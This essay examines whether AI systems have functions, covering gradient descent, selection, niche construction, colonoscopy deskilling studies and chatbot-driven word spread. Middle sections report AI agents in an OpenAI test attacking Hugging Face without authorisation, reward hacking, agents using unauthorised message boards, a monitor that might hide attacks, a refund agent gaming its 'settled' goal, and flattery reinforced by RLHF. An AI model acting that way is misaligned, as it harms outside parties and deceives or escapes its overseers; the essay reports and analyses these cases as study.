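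Engineers designed that controller, which did not learn its method from data. *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (Kovatchev et al., 2024) reports a trial of a neural network that was trained to reproduce the doses a conventional controller would give. Fifteen adults spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, using the network in one and the conventional controller in the other, in random order. Their glucose was in range 86 per cent of the time with the network and 87 per cent with the conventional controller. The trial was too small and short to establish that the two are equally safe, but it suggests that a learned controller can have the same function as a designed one, since both fail if they let the wearer's glucose go too high or too low.

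The wearer does some of the upkeep by charging the pump, refilling it with insulin and replacing the sensor. But the wearer didn't make the device, so it resembles a burrow that an owl takes over and repairs. It is among the most organ-like artifacts people use, judged by how much the body relies on it and how soon it would fail without maintenance, although the wearer could go back to injections. Rodrigues is right that humanity could exist without AI, but some people can depend heavily on something the species doesn't need, as they do with insulin pumps.

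A general chatbot does nothing comparable for the body. Its users hardly maintain it either, although people supply some of what goes into it. Noller cites research by Shumailov and colleagues showing that models gradually lose rare but important patterns when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. Developers therefore seem to need a continuing supply of text from people. This is better evidence for Rodrigues's claim than the fact that people built the first chatbots.

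It can also be unclear whether a chatbot has failed. Someone who asks for the date of a battle wants the right one. But training tends to reward confident answers over admissions of ignorance, according to work by Kalai and colleagues, which Noller also cites. A model that guesses wrongly may therefore be doing what its training rewarded while failing its user. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* offers a different explanation for such errors, which is that experience continually corrects people's beliefs, whereas a language model extends patterns in text. On both explanations, the wrong date is a failure because the user, not the chatbot, needed the right one.

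The company's agent is even less like physiology. Suppose a retailer uses one to handle refunds. The agent might keep the backlog of claims steady, which is a kind of regulation, but nobody's temperature or blood sugar depends on the backlog. The retailer's managers also decide what counts as a good result, so if they want to pay out as little as possible, an agent that rejects every claim it legally can is working properly.

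### Which humans does the system serve?

The refund agent serves the retailer but fails a customer with a fair complaint. Many artifacts with several makers and users lead to similar conflicts. Unlike seat belts and cathedrals, an AI model can be given instructions by several parties while it is in use. The developer trains the model. An operator, a business that builds a product on the model, adds standing instructions, and the user then makes requests.

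A camping shop, for example, might instruct its chatbot to recommend the shop's own brand. A customer asks for the cheapest tent that will survive a storm, and the chatbot suggests an own-brand tent that leaks. This serves the shop but not the customer, and it may not serve the developer either, who has no interest in tents but wants a reputation for honest answers. Artiga's theory requires that someone with control over the artifact intend its effect, but the shop, the customer and the developer all have some control, so this doesn't single out one of them. It seems best to conclude that the chatbot has several functions, including selling the shop's tents and helping customers choose one, and that a single answer can fulfil one function and fail another.

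Noller discusses a related argument by Haraldsen, who thinks that such conflicts set digital technology apart from earlier aids to thinking. People who trained their memories or wrote things down were mostly serving their own goals, but many digital systems have what Haraldsen calls "economic agency", meaning that they advance corporate interests that differ from their users' interests. The contrast is not absolute, since newspapers have long depended on advertisers, but it does hold for notebooks, which don't reorganize their contents to benefit the seller. Haraldsen's point also raises a difficulty for Gutoreva and colleagues, because if a commercial chatbot were part of the user's self, part of that self would serve a company's interests.

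"The human organism" can describe the beneficiary of an insulin controller, because one human body needs the insulin, but not the beneficiary of the shop's chatbot. The shop is not an organism, and its owners and customers are all human but want different things. Humanity as a whole is not an organism either, at least on Montévil and Mossio's conditions, because each person is already a closed system.

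Rodrigues writes in his commentary that "AI is us", but also that the main creators of AI systems generally expand structures of domination and control. If he is right about the creators, their systems serve some people at the expense of others, and calling AI "us" obscures this.

The choice of words also affects who takes the blame when something goes wrong. Rodrigues warns that companies can use talk of autonomous AI to escape responsibility by claiming that they lost control. Calling AI a human phenotype could have a similar effect, because it attributes the system to humanity rather than to a particular company. Microsoft says that the people who build AI systems are responsible for them and can't delegate that responsibility to models or share it with models. This position is easier to apply, but developers and operators still have to settle how much responsibility each bears.

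### How much of the upkeep do people still do?

Rodrigues includes the design of algorithms in his claim of total dependence, and developers' own figures provide a partial test of that claim. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

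The figure is the share of lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It may be too low, because the tracking has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. It also doesn't measure how important those lines are. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic thinks almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. With that increase, people could still be writing as much code as before. If they wrote a fifth of the eightfold output, that would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. The true amount is probably lower, since Claude's share was above 80 per cent and other software generated some of the rest.

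Estimates of how much AI speeds up the work also differ widely. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the effect was equivalent to staff working about 1.55 times as fast.

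Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives figures for research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale used, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). By August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading, or AL4, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work. None of the work that Anthropic measured reached AL5.

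According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's method was to draw about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and group them, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the grades. Anthropic was therefore relying on its own product to judge how much that product does. It acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

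Outside checks have so far been only partly public. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, which had several plausible explanations.

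If the figures are even roughly right, AI systems help with their own upkeep, unlike most other artifacts, such as termite mounds. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work thought it would have taken a person four years. People no longer do all the work of designing and maintaining these systems, so Rodrigues's word "total" is wrong if it refers to who does the work.

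It could still be right about whether the work would continue without people. A person sets and supervises even the tasks that Claude leads. The figures also cover only software and research at one company, so they leave out the people who make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres, and no model can run without those people.

However, people are doing less of the supervision themselves. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a person. People still decide what the monitors look for and what happens when something is found, but they see only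 a tiny part of what the agents do.

People have kept more control over what the work is for. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-based agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. By those rules the project was a near-complete success, but the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys, which made it less useful to a company that needs to supervise its largest models.

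## Can a trained AI system have functions its makers did not give it?

A smith chooses the shape of a hammer's head, but developers can train a neural network to solve a problem without designing how it does so. They choose the network's size, its data and the measure of success, and training then adjusts its weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions. Any structure that forms among the weights is there because it lowered an error or raised a reward, and the developers may not know it exists. Anyone who traces an artifact's function to its maker therefore has to explain where the functions of these structures come from.

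### One step of training

A language model first learns to predict text, through a procedure described in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023). The model receives a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of every possible next token. The training program compares this estimate with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable in that context.

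Suppose the passage begins "The capital of Poland is" and the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2. A common measure of the error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. It would be zero if the model were certain of the right answer. For each weight *w*, the program calculates how steeply the loss *L* would rise if the weight increased slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

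*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The number *η* sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 0.8 and *η* is 0.01, the weight falls to 0.492. After every weight has changed, "Warsaw" might have a probability of 0.21, and the loss would be about 1.56. This method, called gradient descent, works by making many such small improvements. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes it as the standard way to train such systems.

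### Is this selection?

Gradient descent seems unlike natural selection because it changes a single network and produces no offspring. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. On this account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as those just before it.

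He adapts an example from Dawkins, a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters that has to spell a particular phrase. Guessing a whole combination at random every second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the phrase should appear within about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock. Arthur makes the same point with a lottery ticket, where it doesn't matter whether someone copies the correct numbers onto a new ticket or rubs out the wrong ones on the old one.

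Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, but they fit his first condition badly. The wheels of the lock spin blindly, whereas each training step moves the weights in a calculated direction. Training does start with some blind variation, because developers usually give the weights random initial values. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats these values as the variation on which gradient descent acts, but describes the process as highly directed. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) proposes that variation continues during training. In its account, gradient steps strengthen useful features, and random combinations of those features, which were previously just noise, become candidates for strengthening in later steps.

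However, the selected-effect account doesn't obviously require blind variation. If breeders could order long-eared Basset Hounds from a laboratory, and kept ordering them because long ears trap scent, the ears would still exist because of what they do. The account requires a history in which a part's effects explain why the part is there. Training provides such a history whenever it strengthens a part because that part lowered the loss on earlier examples.

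Millikan requires copying for functions that come directly from selection. Someone who accepts this requirement can still reach a similar conclusion through her idea of derived functions. People use a training program to lower the loss, and the program does this by producing parts that lower it. The parts then derive their functions from the program's, as a web derives its function from the spider's web-building behaviour. On this account, the parts' functions trace back to people, but people supplied only the general aim of lowering the loss, not the particular job of each part.

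### What is a learned part for?

The parts are not always easy to identify. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how a model names capital cities. At certain layers, the model adds a particular vector, or list of numbers, to its internal state, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers inserted the same vector while the model processed other countries, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The insertion had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the vector is at most part of the mechanism.

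This mechanism seems to be for naming capitals. But the same paper describes a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. Most people still write "Warsaw", and so does the model. "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer to a factual question, but it is still a correct prediction of what people write.

To decide which standard applies, the paper uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea that success is whatever helped to stabilise a behaviour in the past. Frogs snap at small dark things in the air, but the habit became established because those things were usually flies, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. Shea allows three kinds of stabilising process: natural selection, contribution to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback, which includes training. During the first stage of training, the feedback depends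 only on which token comes next, so the mechanism's function is to help predict text, and it hasn't failed when it produces "Warsaw".

Many developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its ratings become the reward for further training. Reviewers can reject an answer because it is false, so a part that survives this stage may have the function of helping to produce true answers. But the reviewers' feedback is limited by what they know, so if they hadn't heard about Kraków either, they would approve of "Warsaw".

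Coelho Mollo and Millière use a similar argument to explain how a model's internal states could be about the world, and not only about text. They draw on teleosemantic theories, which explain what a state represents partly by its function. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), their 2026 version requires that the state carry information about something in the world, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information. In 2023 they thought models trained with RLHF were particularly likely to qualify.

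If they are right, a model's states can have meaning that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them, but that is still a long way from having aims. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that models understand anything, and they doubt that grounded states are enough for agency. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) cautions that teleosemantics explains what a representation is about but was not designed to explain how representations first arise. A theory of function can explain what the capital-city mechanism is for once it exists, but not why training produced this mechanism instead of another.

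### Function and goal

Some philosophers define functions by goals, where a goal is something a system steers towards by changing its behaviour when circumstances change. Mossio and colleagues reject this approach, partly because the usual definition of a goal also covers physical systems that settle into equilibrium, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. They also cite the objection that defining functions this way can make harmful behaviour count as functional.

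The refund agent from the camping and retail examples shows how function and goal can differ. Suppose the retailer wants to pay valid claims, but the agent earned a reward during training whenever the records showed a claim as settled.

| | In the refund agent | What explains it | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of the whole system | Paying valid claims | The retailer's purpose in using it | A valid claim goes unpaid |
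| Function of a learned part | Recognising receipts | The part's contribution to reward during training | The part overlooks a receipt |
| Goal the system pursues | Getting claims marked as settled | How the trained behaviour carries over to new cases | A claim stays open |

During training, paying valid claims and getting them marked as settled might always have happened together, so an agent with either goal would have earned the same rewards. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent finds a way to mark a claim as settled without paying it. The retailer never wanted that, so the goal of getting claims marked as settled doesn't come from the retailer's purpose. Nor is it the function of the part that recognises receipts, since that part works equally well whichever goal the agent pursues.

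### Does success keep a model in use?

The organizational account is stricter about learned parts, because it requires a part to help maintain the system that maintains it. The capital-city mechanism doesn't do this while the model answers a question. Using the weights doesn't wear them out, and a correct answer doesn't repair them or supply the computer with electricity. During training, the mechanism survives because it lowers the loss, but a separate program changes the weights, and a low loss doesn't keep that program running.

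Deployment could create a wider loop. Good answers attract customers, and their payments give the developer a reason to keep the model running. Each part that contributes to good answers would thus help to preserve the model. But a part's success doesn't reliably keep the model in existence, because a company may withdraw a model when a newer one is cheaper, even if every part of the old one still works as well as ever.

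Retraining also preserves a model's mechanisms only some of the time. They can carry over when the developer trains the existing model further, as long as they remain useful. A new model trained from random weights may learn a similar mechanism from similar text, but it inherits nothing directly from the old one.

Both routes depend on human choices about what to sell, retire and retrain. Maize also depends on farmers' choices, so this dependence doesn't rule out a function. But maize roots maintain the plant directly, whatever the farmer decides. No part of today's models maintains the model in this way, so on the organizational account their parts have functions at most within a larger arrangement that includes people, like the hammer that passes between the smith and the carpenter. That arrangement would depend less on people if AI systems decided which models to keep and how to retrain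 them.

### An attack that nobody asked for

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, without authorisation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack could have been a malfunction, a by-product of training, or the system pursuing an end of its own.

By OpenAI's standards, the agents clearly failed. OpenAI meant them to work separately on assigned tasks, and many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside those tasks. But "malfunction" also suggests that something broke, whereas the blog post *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026) points out that AI companies deliberately develop the capabilities that made the attack possible. If anything was broken, it was partly the test, because some tasks were unintentionally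 impossible. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the hardest 22 per cent.

Fortune describes the behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its developers wanted. The AI Alignment Forum post *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* also attributes it to "score-seeking", the pursuit of a high score regardless of instructions or side effects. On this reading, training selected for persistence in getting high scores, and the attack was a by-product. METR's evidence broadly fits this. METR used an AI system to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining in, and 97 showed interest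 in the program they expected to score them, but METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

If similar conduct had earned rewards earlier in training, then on the selected-effect account the tendency to behave that way would have the function of raising scores and would not be a by-product, even though nobody at OpenAI intended this. The Alignment Forum post guesses that OpenAI's training never rewarded breaking into other companies. But METR reports OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If this helped them to earn rewards, using message boards could have acquired a function that no developer gave it, while attacking a company remained a by-product.

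It is also partly true that the agents had ends of their own. They kept trying new approaches when old ones failed, so they were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not set. Some even gave up their own chance of passing to get information for other agents, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. But none of this shows that the agents had needs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that was not intended for release, so high scores would not have led to wider use by customers. METR reports that even OpenAI's researchers had no access to it during the investigation.

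A goal doesn't have to concern survival, as chess players show. If the agents' goals were enough like intentions, they could, on an intention-based theory, give functions to things they made. Their message board was for sharing discoveries, and no person had planned it for that. It would then be an artifact whose function came from AI systems and not directly from people. Someone who thinks only living things can have intentions would have to trace the board's function to the training that produced the agents' behaviour, or deny that the board had a function.

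Different evidence would help assess each reading. Developers could repeat the test with solvable tasks to see how much the impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour. Training records could show whether similar behaviour had been rewarded, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to examine both the "motives" behind the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

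Researchers could distinguish score-seeking from a broader aim by changing what earns a high score and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Another test, suggested in the Alignment Forum post, is whether the same model would report the attack if its job were to monitor other agents. A score-seeking monitor would normally report it, because that would improve its score. A monitor that hid the attack might share an aim with the attackers, although training models to cooperate could also lead a monitor to hide it, according to the post.

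None of these outcomes would show that the agents lacked a derived function. A sheepdog that kills sheep still has the function of herding them, and it has failed by that standard. Similarly, OpenAI's purpose could determine the agents' function without determining their behavior. A system whose function comes from people may still disobey them, and disobedience alone doesn't show that it has needs of its own.

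### Parasites, lures and flattery

Some parasites Dawkins describes spread by changing how their hosts behave, and AI systems that steer their users might seem similar. Suppose a company offers two versions of a chatbot, people return more often to the one that flatters them, and the company then makes more copies of that version. The difference between the versions affects what users do, which in turn affects which version spreads. This meets the conditions of Dawkins's test if we substitute model versions for gene variants. Unlike nests, models also pass on their variations, because copies preserve any changes to the weights.

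But the company profits, not the chatbot. An angler's lure also steers an animal's behavior, and anglers keep buying the lures that catch the most fish, yet the lure doesn't benefit from the catch. As long as the company keeps the flattering version because it brings in money, the chatbot is more like a lure than a parasite.

The comparison with parasites works better when the company loses too. Suppose it wants accurate answers, but its reviewers prefer a flattering answer to an equally accurate plain one in 60 of 100 pairs. The network that learns their preferences will tend to rate flattering answers more highly, and training will reinforce the flattery. It spreads because of the reviewers' bias, much as a young cuckoo gets fed because it exploits a reed warbler's readiness to feed its chicks. But the cuckoo needs the food, while the flattering habit only becomes more common. Neither the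 company nor the user has to benefit.

Dawkins's way of thinking can explain how a chatbot's habit of flattering users spreads without anyone having wanted it to. It doesn't follow that the chatbot has interests that the flattery serves. Reed warblers have to evolve better defences against cuckoos over many generations, but a company that notices the flattery can change what it rewards in the next round of training. It has less reason to do so if flattered users are its best customers.

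## How do AI systems change the people who build and use them?

Someone who spends months with a flattering chatbot may come to expect flattery, and may then reward it when rating answers used to train the next version. This is niche construction, because people build AI systems that change the conditions in which people learn, work and choose, and those people then build more systems. In Lewontin's equations, AI would be part of an environment that depends on the organism.

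AI systems could change a person's skills within months, a population's habits of speech within a few years, and how common certain genes are over many generations. Researchers have measured effects of AI on skill and on language, with mixed results, but AI is too new for anyone to have seen an effect on genes.

### Do doctors lose the skills that AI takes over?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of how well doctors do this is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

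Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days but not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In the three months before AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without AI (145 of 648). After adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent, with a margin of error from 11 to 47 per cent.

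Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

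Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. Yet a randomised trial had found that the same system raised detection by about a fifth. Perhaps doctors looked less carefully even when the AI was on, or the patients or the workload had changed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also stayed almost the same, although these were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

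A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Their apparent lasting gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each examination. The doctors who had found polyps least often before AI performed few of the later examinations, which raised the average.

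The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also couldn't detect a decline in spotting polyps smaller than 5 mm.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* also reports that detection without AI held steady, even among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before. This 2025 study covers three years at a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms, and compares 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it. The arrangement was similar to the Polish one but lasted much longer.

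Together, these results make a large loss of skill at every clinic unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller loss or a loss at only some clinics. The doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned colonoscopy without AI. People who have AI from their first day of training might never learn to work without it, and before-and-after comparisons of trained doctors can't test this.

### Picking up words from a chatbot

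A controlled experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary in one short session. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the other word 17 per cent. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent.

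Each person encountered a randomly chosen synonym, so the chatbot's choice of word caused the difference. But the second test came only minutes after the game. The experiment also compared one word with another, not chatbots with people, so it doesn't show that we copy chatbots more than we copy friends.

Yakura and colleagues looked for the same effect in everyday speech by analysing 824,634 podcast episodes, after screening out scripted speech. They estimated how common each word that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", would have been without ChatGPT, using a combination of other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common in science and technology podcasts than estimated. It was only 9 per cent above the estimate across podcasts on all subjects, and 7 per cent below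 it in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most strongly, 28 became more common and eight became less common.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and by the end of the data it was 15 per cent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in the sample of all subjects. It began to fall at about the time OpenAI released a newer model for free and people began to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. This may be because speakers avoid a word once they associate it with chatbots, but keep using the ones they haven't noticed.

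*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also reports a moderate rise in some AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but doesn't attribute it to chatbots. Some of these words may have been becoming more common anyway, as "dude" and "awesome" did in the 2000s. Chatbots could have learned them from people and then helped them spread. The podcast study's estimates are meant to address this problem, but they are valid only if nothing else affected the words ChatGPT uses unusually often at the same time.

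Evidence from academic talks is harder to interpret. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences and found that words such as "significant" had become more frequent in both abstracts and talks. But a speaker may be reading from notes that a chatbot helped write, in which case the word hasn't necessarily entered the speaker's own vocabulary.

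### Text that later people and later models inherit

AI-associated words have spread much faster in writing than in speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* suggests that this is mostly because people use AI tools to write, not because their own language has changed so quickly. Either way, later generations will read the text, and developers will collect some of it to train future models.

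This is a form of ecological inheritance, but text doesn't wear away as a dam does. Suppose that the stock of public text grows by 10 per cent a year and that models write half of the new text. If *s* is the model-written share of the whole stock, then

*s*(next) = (*s* + 0.1 × 0.5) / 1.1

The share of model-written text would rise from zero to 4.5 per cent after one year and 19 per cent after five. If people then stopped publishing such text, the share would still be about 12 per cent five years later, because only new human writing would reduce it.

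The share of text written by AI systems is easy to count only where someone records who wrote what. Anthropic, for example, can trace most of its new code to Claude, and its engineers and later versions of Claude will have to work with that code. For most other text, researchers have to infer the share from signs such as how often certain words appear.

Suppose a word appeared in 1 per cent of scientific abstracts before chatbots existed, appears in 5 per cent of abstracts that models write, and now appears in 1.8 per cent of all abstracts. The model-written share would then be

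(1.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 20 per cent

But people may have picked up the word too. If it now appears in 1.4 per cent of the abstracts people write unaided, the estimated share written by models is only (1.8 − 1.4) / (5 − 1.4), or about 11 per cent. Counting "delve" can also underestimate the share, because GPT-5 uses the word much less often than earlier models and much of its writing would be missed. The more people and models influence each other's language, the less reliable such estimates become.

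The main known risk to later models is the gradual loss of rare patterns mentioned earlier. It is too early to measure the effect on people who grow up with such text, because children who started learning to read when ChatGPT appeared are only about ten. The preprint *Technology Design for Epistemic Niche Construction in the AI Era* argues that the tools and practices people build for learning reshape their thinking, and that designers of educational technology should take this into account.

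### Who benefits and who is harmed?

Niche construction can help some people and harm others. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2026) uses this idea to explain what makes a technology disruptive. It defines a technological niche disruption as a process that interrupts or overturns the settled way a person or group deals with their surroundings. The same technology can therefore be disruptive for one person and not for another. Disruption isn't always harmful, since the old way of life may have been bad, but adapting always involves some burden.

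People can adapt to a technology by moving somewhere it hasn't reached, changing themselves by learning new skills, or changing their surroundings, for example by regulating the technology or getting rid of it. All three take resources that some people lack, such as money, time or political influence. Developers and companies also have far more say than most users over what gets built. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* concludes that disruptions tend to reflect existing inequalities and help sustain them.

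Colonoscopy is a useful test of this account because there is evidence of both gains and losses. The clearest gain is for patients whose doctors have AI available. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on a project that gave the devices to randomly selected facilities of the US Veterans Health Administration. The odds of finding an adenoma were 22 per cent higher with the devices available, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

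The same technology may harm other patients. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports a 39 per cent increase in removals of hyperplastic polyps, many of which may be unnecessary. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more very small polyps prevents deaths. If the Polish result reflects a real loss of skill, patients are worse off when a doctor who is used to AI examines them without it.

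That last group fits the account well. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, and patients had no say in how its use on other days might affect their doctor. They may have been worse off because of a technology that they didn't choose and that didn't help them.

The rest of the evidence fits the account less well. In Norway, AI helped the less experienced doctors and made no clear difference to the experienced ones, so the most skilled people didn't gain the most. It is also doubtful that marks on a screen count as a disruption, because the definition requires people to find new ways of doing things, not just adjust the old ones. The account helps identify who might be affected and how much control they have, but it can't predict whether doctors will become worse at detection when working without AI, which only studies of their work can establish.

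### Genes and shared descent

*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* leaves genetic effects out of its case studies because many of the technologies people now debate are too recent to have had any. In the earlier beaver example, a helpful gene variant took about 45 generations to reach half the population. In humans, 45 generations would take more than a thousand years, and ChatGPT has existed for about four years.

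Much sooner than that, AI could affect who has children. An insulin controller, for example, might help some people with diabetes live longer and have more children. This would alter selection if the people it helped differed genetically from others. The trials described earlier measured blood glucose, not how many children people had.

The biologist Paul Rainey considers a more distant possibility, that people and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he uses this term for something that reproduces as a whole and passes on its variations, so that natural selection can act on it as a unit. Complex cells began this way, when two kinds of microbe joined and came to reproduce together.

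Tools, dams and cities change the selection their makers face, but they haven't joined with their makers in this way. In an earlier preprint, Rainey argued that this is because people and animals have to rebuild these things each time, and because maker and artifact have no joint line of descent.

The need for rebuilding can't be decisive, because some termite mounds last for many generations, while every beaver has to grow its own teeth. In the published version, Rainey no longer relies on this reason. He accepts that dams and tools can outlast their makers, but says they typically remain part of the environment and don't become part of how the next generation develops.

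The lack of joint descent is a better reason. An unrelated colony can move into an old termite mound, so the mound's history can differ from the colony's family tree. Chatbots and their users also lack joint descent, because millions of unrelated people use the same model, and children don't inherit a version descended from the one their parents used. Rainey thinks people and AI would have to reproduce as a unit to become one evolutionary individual, for example through a stable rule by which children receive AI systems derived from their parents' own.
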